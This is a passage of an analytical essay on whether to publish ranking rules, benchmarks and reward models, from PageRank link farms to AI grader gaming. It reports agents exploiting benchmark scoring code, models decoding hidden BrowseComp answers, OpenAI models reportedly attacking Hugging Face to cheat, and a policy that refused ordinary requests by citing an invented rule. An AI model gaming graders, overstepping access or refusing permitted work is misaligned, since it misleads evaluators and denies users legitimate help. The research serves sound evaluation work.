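Google's ranking method moved in the opposite direction, from a published formula to a mostly secret one. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then at Stanford University, described their new search engine in a paper. They complained that companies published so little about search that it remained "largely a black art". Their central idea, PageRank, was that a page matters if pages that matter link to it:

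PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ))

Here T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to page A, C(T) is the number of links on page T, and d is usually 0.85. A page with no incoming links scores 0.15, and the average score is about 1.

In a companion paper, Page, Brin and two colleagues argued that commercial interests would find PageRank hard to manipulate, because a page would need links from an important page or from many unimportant ones, and buying links costs money. But unimportant pages turned out to be very cheap to make. Suppose someone creates k empty pages that each link only to a target page, and the target links back to all of them. Solving the formula for the target gives

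PR(target) = (1 + dk) / (1 + d)

With 1,000 empty pages, the target scores 460 times the average, even if no one else links to it. Search engines can refuse to index such pages or discount their links, so the real gain would be smaller.

Spammers built link farms, groups of sites that exist to link to one another, and wrote software that left links in blog comments. From 2000 Google also displayed a rough PageRank for any page, from 0 to 10, in a browser toolbar. This gave the public query access to the grader, and link sellers used the number to set prices. In 2002 the company Search King began brokering links priced by PageRank. Google lowered Search King's rankings, and the company sued and lost. Google stopped updating the toolbar's figures in 2013 and removed them in 2016.

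By then Google was using hundreds of signals and disclosing little about how it combined them. In April 2012 it introduced Penguin, a change aimed at link schemes, but declined to name the signals involved because people might use them to game the results. It estimated that users would notice the change in about 3% of English-language searches.

Secrecy did not stop people from buying links, because they still knew that links counted. In February 2011 the *New York Times* reported that J.C. Penney, an American department store, ranked at the top of Google's results for many kinds of products. Someone had paid to place thousands of links to the store on unrelated websites. The company denied any involvement. Google intervened manually, and within two hours the store fell from first to 71st in searches for one type of luggage.

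In a 2024 study, Janek Bevendorff and colleagues at German universities followed 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Pages that ranked higher showed more signs of optimisation, carried more affiliate links (which pay the site when a reader buys something) and tended to have poorer text. Google's changes reduced the problem only for a while. The researchers couldn't see the ranking rules, so they inferred optimisation from features of the pages, and an optimised page can still be useful.

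Google made many other changes as it became more secretive about its ranking rule, so it's hard to tell how much publishing the rule helped spammers or how much secrecy stopped them. It hired people to penalise cheats, gave website owners a way to mark links that should not count, and added signals so that each one mattered less. Meanwhile, the money that a high ranking could earn grew enormously, which would have attracted spammers to a secret rule too.

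Search engines before Google mostly kept their rules private, and spammers filled pages with repeated keywords to fool them. PageRank was public but harder to game at first, because getting links from other people takes more work than repeating a word on one's own page. This fits the theory of strategic classification, in which a published rule works only while the features it rewards are hard to fake. Answer length, like keyword repetition, is fairly easy to fake.

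### Benchmarks as public graders

AI developers also publish graders as benchmarks, so that others can check and compare results. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten popular benchmarks for AI agents resist deliberate gaming. They built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's scoring code, look for eight kinds of flaw and write an exploit. The exploit had to run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

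BenchJack found 219 flaws. Its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. The most damaging flaws were usually basic. In some benchmarks, the agent and the scoring program shared an environment, so the agent could interfere with its own grading. In others, the scoring program trusted results that the agent could alter. Flaws like these apply to nearly every task, whereas most others affected only one.

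The team then had a coding agent patch each benchmark. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, it was still highly successful on most of them. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, which had sounder designs to begin with, with features such as strong separation between the agent and the grader. After three rounds of attack and repair, that share was below 10% on all four and zero on two. Wang and colleagues conclude that the remaining benchmarks need a redesign.

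BenchJack had white-box access, so its near-perfect scores show how much damage a determined attacker could do with a published grader, but not how often anyone has done it. BenchJack was not tested without the scoring code. Hiding the code would have made the flaws harder to find but would not have removed them, and it would have prevented outsiders from making the repairs.

Other evidence comes from scores that developers or testers actually obtained. The team cites IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers reported 81.4% on SWE-bench. About a quarter of its correct answers came from looking up the fix in the project's own history. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects several more cases. In one, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on the related benchmark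 SWE-bench Pro. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

The share of successes that depended on copying public fixes may be smaller than Cursor's figure, because the model could have solved some of those tasks without copying. More importantly, these models copied public fixes instead of exploiting a published scoring rule, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a policy would game a reward model.

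Partial secrecy has also failed in this setting. The answers to BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find information online, are encoded. Anthropic found two runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decoded the answers, and sixteen in which it tried and failed. According to Rogero, agents can find a benchmark's source code on the software-sharing site GitHub and use it to decode the answers. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given. Proposals to keep part of a benchmark private have to account for agents that try to find that part.

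### Private tests before a public score

Some scoring rules are public, but developers can't copy the people who do the scoring. On the website Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena (now Arena), visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a public formula, the same Bradley–Terry model that underlies most reward models.

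But developers can submit many versions of a model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data covering two million votes and 243 models and found that a few companies had privately tested many unreleased versions and could choose which one to make public. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. This is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models instead of answers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

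The dispute is mostly about how much this helps. Singh and colleagues simulate gains of about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 from testing twenty. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests, with 3,000 votes, and argues that the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. If the versions' measured scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gain from picking the best of N is σ times a known constant for each N, so each estimate implies a value of σ.

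| Estimate | Versions tested | Constant | Gain in points | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, first figure | 10 | 1.54 | 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, second figure | 20 | 1.87 | 50 | 27 |
| LMArena | 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 5 |

LMArena objects that the simulation behind the 100-point figure used an arbitrary spread, and the table shows how much the figure depends on it. If every version is equally good, the spread is only noise in the votes, and it shrinks as votes accumulate. Cohere's researchers tested this by submitting two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them, but each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so LMArena is right that the gap is ordinary noise. But noise still inflates the score of a version chosen because it scored highest. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the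 spread (σ) is about 11, and the best of 27 identical models would gain about 22 points until fresh votes corrected its score.

Developers can gain more by testing versions that really differ, and new votes won't remove that gain. Two variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap more than twice its standard error. LMArena considers this a proper use of the leaderboard because it helps developers find their best model. But the version visitors vote for may not be the one a company releases. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked second on the leaderboard. TechCrunch reported that the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

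Developers can also train on what they learn from the site. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result does not measure a gain on the leaderboard.

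Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of this data, while 83 open-weight models had together received less than a third. LMArena replies that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to every developer, and that larger companies submit more models. If the researchers are right, the advantage came from selective access, and publishing the data would have reduced it.

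*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that Arena publish the score of every version tested and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. Arena has not gone that far. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several versions in private, but it marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted since its release. Because these later votes played no part in choosing the version, they can remove the gain from picking one that scored well by chance. But they come from visitors to the same site, so a model tuned to those visitors' tastes will keep its advantage.

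## Tests of ways to publish and still limit gaming

Some proposals for reward models keep something private to check what is public, much as Arena waits for fresh votes. Others allow full publication and try to make the reward model harder to exploit. Researchers have tested some of these proposals by training policies, others only on fixed pairs of answers, and a few not at all.

### Public design, private content

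In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a compromise of publishing a benchmark's design but hiding its content. The design is what the benchmark's makers want to measure and their evidence that the benchmark measures it. The content includes the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key and the formula that combines the results.

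The College Board, which runs the SAT college entrance test in the US, keeps current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US standards agency NIST keeps the images in its face recognition tests secret and publishes its protocols and results.

Keeping test questions private has drawbacks. The company that runs a hosted AI model can record the questions sent to it, so testers must keep writing new ones. Outsiders can't check the results. Scale AI, which runs a private leaderboard called SEAL, also prepares training data for clients, and Truong and colleagues worry that this data may resemble the test questions.

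Their argument rests on case studies and economic theory, including the coin toss of Ederer and colleagues, not on an experiment. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the test files stopped almost all successful cheating. But Claude Opus 4.6 twice decoded the hidden answers to BrowseComp.

The split works less well for reward models. Truong and colleagues count the scoring rule as content and criticise Chatbot Arena's public formula because developers can optimise for it. A reward model is a scoring rule, so by this reasoning a developer should hide all of it and publish something like a Reward Report. Outsiders then couldn't train against the model or tune their text to it, but they also couldn't reuse it and could do little to audit it.

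Secrecy protects a reward model less than it protects a benchmark, because the developer still trains its own policy on the reward model's scores. Writing new prompts doesn't help either, because a reward model that favours long answers will probably favour them on new prompts too.

The most useful part to copy is the evidence of validity. While training a policy against the reward model, a developer could have people rate the policy at several points, then publish the ratings and when they began to fall. This would give borrowers a good deal of information about the reward model without showing writers which features raise the score.

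### Held-out graders

A commenter on the 2023 proposal suggested an open reward for training and a hidden one for testing. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured what a second set of graders can reveal. The graders were language models. Each medical or scientific question came with a list of weighted criteria, and an answer's score was the weighted share of criteria it met.

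The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against one grader. Three leading models from different companies, which played no part in the training, judged the policy's answers by the same criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training grader newly marked as satisfied but all three judges rejected.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the judges rejected 39% of the new credits on medical questions at the start and 65% by the end. On science questions the share rose from 63% to 75%. In a check on ordinary medical answers, GPT-4o-mini credited an answer wrongly in only about 10% of its judgements, so training had concentrated the policy's gains on the grader's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising, so they did not show when to stop training. On HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, the policy's performance peaked at step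 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain.

A stronger training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, did much better. The judges rejected 15% to 21% of the new medical credits it gave, with no upward trend, and its scores closely tracked theirs. A developer who saw only these results might have concluded that the policy was improving.

The same three judges reached the opposite conclusion when they compared whole answers without the rubric. On medical questions, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and about 9% to errors or faults it should avoid. The training grader and the judges had scored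 answers with the same rubrics, so neither penalised faults the rubrics left out.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran training only once for each combination of grader and subject, and they warn that the judges may share other flaws with the training graders. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrongful credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. For example, both credited answers that met only part of a compound criterion.

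A policy can also learn to fool a grader that it never trained against. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a small Llama policy against a 4-billion-parameter judge and checked it with a larger "gold" judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The gold judge gave the policy higher and higher scores throughout training, and the scores rose faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers read the answers and found that the policy was refusing ordinary requests. Asked for an essay on good habits, it cited an invented rule against writing essays and added a note praising its own refusal.

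The policy used this strategy in all 100 or so answers that the researchers inspected, so anyone who read a few would have noticed. The gold judge still failed to detect the strategy after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target it. GPT-4.1, which came from a different company than the small judge and scored a different benchmark, preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

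This may be partly because the small judge had learned by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. When the researchers trained small judges without that step, policies still gamed them, but the gold judge's scores fell, which exposed the gaming. If a company trains its public grader to imitate its hidden one, the hidden grader may therefore be a poor check on gaming.

### How independent a second grader can be

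Choosing graders from different companies does not make their errors independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such case.

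A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, n is about 2.2. It was similar, about 2.0, when the models compared answers from a reward model benchmark. With a φ of 0.39, three judges would provide about 1.7 independent votes, and adding more judges could never raise that above about 2.6. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges.

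*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. Judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A hidden grader built from a different model is therefore a better check than a second copy of the public grader, but it will still share some errors with the public one.

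Developers can also look for gaming without a second grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted eight known biases in a rubric grader. Policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders. An AI agent that could not see the grader then examined the training runs and flagged all six in which the policy had gamed it. The test is small, but it suggests that an auditor who reads outputs can notice gaming that the score does not show.

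A developer could also use a hidden grader occasionally during training. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, a flawed grader accepted any answer containing a certain word, and the policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader. In runs where a flaw had only stalled progress, using a perfect grader at every tenth step let the policy keep improving, though slowly. Preventing a collapse required a perfect grader at every second step, and the policy still wrote the rewarded word. A grader used this often is no longer held out, so the policy can learn its flaws too.

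### Removing a known quirk

Publishing a quirk is less risky if the developer can remove it, but removal can fail. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a penalty for length made a policy overconfident. With the strongest penalty, which subtracted 8 points per 100 tokens, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, and the share of trivia questions answered correctly fell from 56% to 41%. A ten-token phrase admitting uncertainty reduced the score by 0.8 points, so dropping such phrases increased the policy's reward unless the reward model added at least that much for them.

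Their proof about fixed audit sets uses one repaired reward model, one audit set and four different starting policies. The audit results are identical in all four cases, but the repair works in the first, works with side effects in the second, moves the quirk elsewhere in the third and makes the answers worse in the fourth. A publisher can therefore test a repair with its own policy and still not know what will happen when a borrower starts from a different one.

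Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repair on at least two starting policies, by best-of-N sampling or by training them, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Even then, a quirk could move to a feature that nobody measured.

They applied part of this test to two published repairs. One reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a set of prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now gave shorter answers higher scores, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the repair. Best-of-N accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points with one of the repaired models. The other repair, which Fein and colleagues had used to remove a length direction, still improved results for four of five reward models.

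Two later methods report larger successes. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit only the last layer of a reward model, which multiplies each internal feature by a weight and adds up the results. They compare sound answers with flawed ones of similar length that the model wrongly prefers, find the directions in its internal activations that separate the two, and reduce the weight on those directions:

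new weights = w − αPw

Pw is the part of the weights w that lies along the unwanted directions, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose a model gives real quality a weight of 3 and false displays of authority a weight of 2. The second weight becomes zero with α = 1 and −0.5 with α = 1.25, so the stronger edit makes the model penalise false displays of authority.

The researchers tested the method on eight open reward models, using legal and general questions. On the kinds of flaw they targeted, the models preferred the sound answer 21.1 percentage points more often than before the edit, and 13.7 points more often than after the better of two retraining methods. They chose an α above 1 for every model (1.10 to 2.50), so every edit reversed the original preference instead of just removing it. This resembles the overcorrection for length that Fein and colleagues suspected in newer reward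 models. A policy might exploit the reversed preference, for instance by adding needless caveats, but comparisons of fixed pairs of answers wouldn't reveal this.

*BiasReducer* also edits the last layer, but it chooses which features to correct for each new dataset, using only the answers and their original scores. Across five reward models, the version that combines several corrections raised accuracy on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. One 7-billion-parameter model had agreed with people on only 20% of the style-conflict pairs. After the edit it agreed on 56%, a large gain but still a weak result.

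Liu and colleagues came closer than the *HARVE* team to the test that Lamparth and colleagues recommend. They used two starting policies, tried both best-of-N selection and training, and had a separate language model rate the answers for quality, verbosity and sycophancy. However, they tested only one of the five reward models this way, and the ratings did not cover confidence, which increased when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length. Their results are better evidence than the *HARVE* team's that a repair can survive optimisation, but they don't rule out that the repair shifted the quirk to a feature that wasn't rated.

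These edits need little computing power, so anyone who downloads a reward model could apply one. But an attacker can learn from a published edit which features the original model overvalues, and copies of the original stay in use. Attackers can also adapt to repairs. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which retraining a judge on the token sequences it had wrongly accepted prevented every collapse in training, but a new search found sequences that the repaired judge wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

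### Combining reward models

A developer can train several reward models instead of correcting one, and distrust answers on which they disagree. In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported that such ensembles nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n selection, in a simulation like that of Gao and colleagues. Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models in an ensemble shared some errors.

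*Alignment Tampering* tests a harder case, in which the quirk comes from the policy. The researchers trained a policy so that, on prompts containing "can you", its good answers tended to mention AI and its poor ones did not. A judge that ranked the answers by quality therefore usually chose the ones that mentioned AI. After ordinary RLHF, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%.

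They then tried three reward models that other researchers had designed to resist gaming. WARM, a low-compute kind of ensemble, averages the weights of several reward models. With WARM, the keyword still spread to every answer, and the trained policy's answers beat the original's more than 90% of the time. RRM, which uses extra training data to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, held the keyword to 67% of answers, but the win rate reached only 70%. InfoRM, which is designed to discard irrelevant detail from the model's internal representation, held the keyword to 59% of answers, with a win rate of 64%. RRM and InfoRM therefore limited the keyword, but they also limited much of the improvement in quality.

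Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers had a similar drawback. The keyword spread quickly in the first three rounds and much less in the fifth, when quality also improved more slowly. The audit evidence showed that switching to other developers' reward models didn't help. The keyword stopped spreading only when the researchers made answers with and without it about equally good.

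The researchers built this link between quality and keyword on purpose, and their method also amplified mentions of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike. They don't know whether the link arises in ordinary training. Where it does, keeping the reward model secret offers no protection, because a policy or a writer can put an advertisement in a good answer without knowing anything about the grader. A remedy would have to act on the answers themselves, for example by comparing versions with and without the advertisement.

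### A legal compromise

European law already deals with a similar conflict between transparency and gaming in rankings. Article 5 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1150, which has applied since July 2020, requires online marketplaces and search engines to describe the main parameters that determine ranking and explain their relative importance. It does not require them to disclose algorithms, or information that would "with reasonable certainty" enable someone to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

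The exemption lets a company say it ranks sellers by price, delivery speed and reviews without publishing the exact weights. Under such a rule, X could have named the reactions that raise a post's score without revealing how many likes a reply was worth. A seller would still learn what to work on, but could not calculate which small change would help most.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The comparable rule, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommendation systems and the reasons for each one's relative importance. It has no exemption for manipulation, but platforms can keep the details private because they have to disclose only the main parameters.

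The Act also lets some outsiders examine the largest platforms' systems without giving every writer the same information. Under Article 40, regulators can require a company to explain how its recommendation system works and how it tested the system. Approved researchers can obtain data to study certain risks, although a platform can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or create serious security weaknesses.

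Neither law requires a company to publish the reward model it uses to train a chatbot. A similar rule for reward models could require companies to publish a list of what each model rewards and give regulators and approved auditors access to the weights. The list would omit any quirk the company hadn't discovered, so the auditors' access would matter more than the list. No study measures whether the European rules have reduced gaming or merely left outsiders less informed.

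### The remedies compared

Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind of grader error. Only seven of the studies they surveyed tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. The table shows how the remedies above were tested.

| Remedy | What stays public | Gaming it can limit | Main cost | How well tested |
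|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public design, private content | Purpose, rubric and evidence of validity | Outsiders training against the model or writing to suit it | No reuse and little outside auditing | Case studies of benchmarks, no experiment |
| Held-out grader | The training grader | Overoptimisation, if the developer stops when the two graders diverge | Extra judging, and a second grader with different flaws | Training experiments, with clear failures when graders shared a flaw |
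| Trusted grader during training | The ordinary grader | Exploits that the trusted grader rejects | A sound grader for up to half of the steps | Planted flaws in simple tasks |
| Editing out a known quirk | The repaired model, and possibly the edit | Use of that quirk by policies and writers | Little computing, but the quirk may move | Mostly fixed pairs, with some policy training |
| Ensembles and robust reward models | Some or all of the models | Exploits that fool only some members | More training, and sometimes smaller gains in quality | Simulations, with failure when bias accompanies quality |
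| Legal duty to disclose main parameters | Main criteria and their relative importance | Fine-tuning of text to exact weights | Reliance on the company's account, unless auditors have access | In force for ranking, effect on gaming unmeasured |
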